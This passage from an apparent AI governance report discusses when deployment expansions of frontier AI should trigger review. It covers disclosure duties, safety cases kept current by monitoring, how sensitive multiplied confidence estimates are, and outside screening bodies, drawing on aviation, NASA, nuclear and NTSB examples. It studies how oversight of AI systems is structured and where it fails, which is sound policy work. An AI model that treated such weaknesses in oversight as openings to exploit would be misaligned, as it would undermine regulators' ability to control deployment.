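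The duty would cost a company little and would not delay a harmless expansion. It would also expose decisions that are now hard to see, such as nuclear operators' decisions to screen changes out of further review. But a company can meet the duty with a page of standard phrases and go ahead anyway, and outsiders may lack the information to challenge it.

The duty would be more useful if the company had to state the facts its decision depended on. If Boeing had published its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, pilots and safety engineers outside the company could have questioned it before the aircraft entered service. Companies will sometimes have a legitimate reason to keep something secret, particularly a security weakness, but they could give the full statement to a regulator and publish a shorter one.

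### Safety cases that monitoring keeps up to date

An operator could update its safety case continuously as it learns from use, rather than waiting for a particular event. A review would become mandatory when the evidence no longer supported the claim that the system is safe. As with the running estimate of risk that Clymer and colleagues describe, the operator could detect danger this way even if it releases nothing new.

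The difficulty is deciding when the evidence has become too weak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. If the components are independent and each has probability q of being correct, confidence in the whole is q⁷. Assessors would therefore need about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall. With 95% confidence in each, the overall figure would be only about 70%.

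A trigger based on this number could be very sensitive to assessors' opinions. If they lowered their confidence in one component from 99.3% to 98%, the total would fall to about 94% and the company would have to stop expanding. A company that wanted to continue would need to raise its estimate by only about one percentage point. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a different structure might help, such as one where several separate arguments support the same claim. They also found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even if the final number is unreliable. They recommend that people outside the company search for flaws.

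Monitoring also does little good if nobody acts on it. Decision Research's *Learning and Adaptive Management* observes that adaptive management, in which agencies treat policies as carefully monitored experiments, has rarely succeeded, partly because institutions respond inflexibly. Pistillo reports that some researchers similarly expect AI developers to continue scaling even if they cannot make a convincing safety case. He suggests phasing in the duty to act on safety cases as the methods improve. Meanwhile, a regulator could tie the trigger to something more definite within the safety case, such as the number of successful attacks, and leave the overall confidence estimate as background for reviewers.

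### An outside body that does the screening

The remaining option is to have someone else decide whether a full assessment is due, but let the operator carry it out. This directly addresses the conflict of interest and costs less than an outside assessment of every expansion.

However, an outside body may know too little to screen changes well if it depends on the operator for information, as NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project teams. The workload could also overwhelm it. At the rate nuclear operators screen changes, an outside body would have to make about 950 decisions a year for a single plant with two reactors.

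The review body could leave routine changes to the operator and screen only certain expansions, such as a new group of users or access to a new kind of tool. GPT-5.6 went through two large expansions in its first six weeks, a manageable number. To avoid NASA's problem, the body would need its own funding, access to internal records and the ability to run tests. The NTSB's record suggests that this kind of independence can give an organisation influence even without the power to issue orders. It has made more than 10,000 safety recommendations, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.
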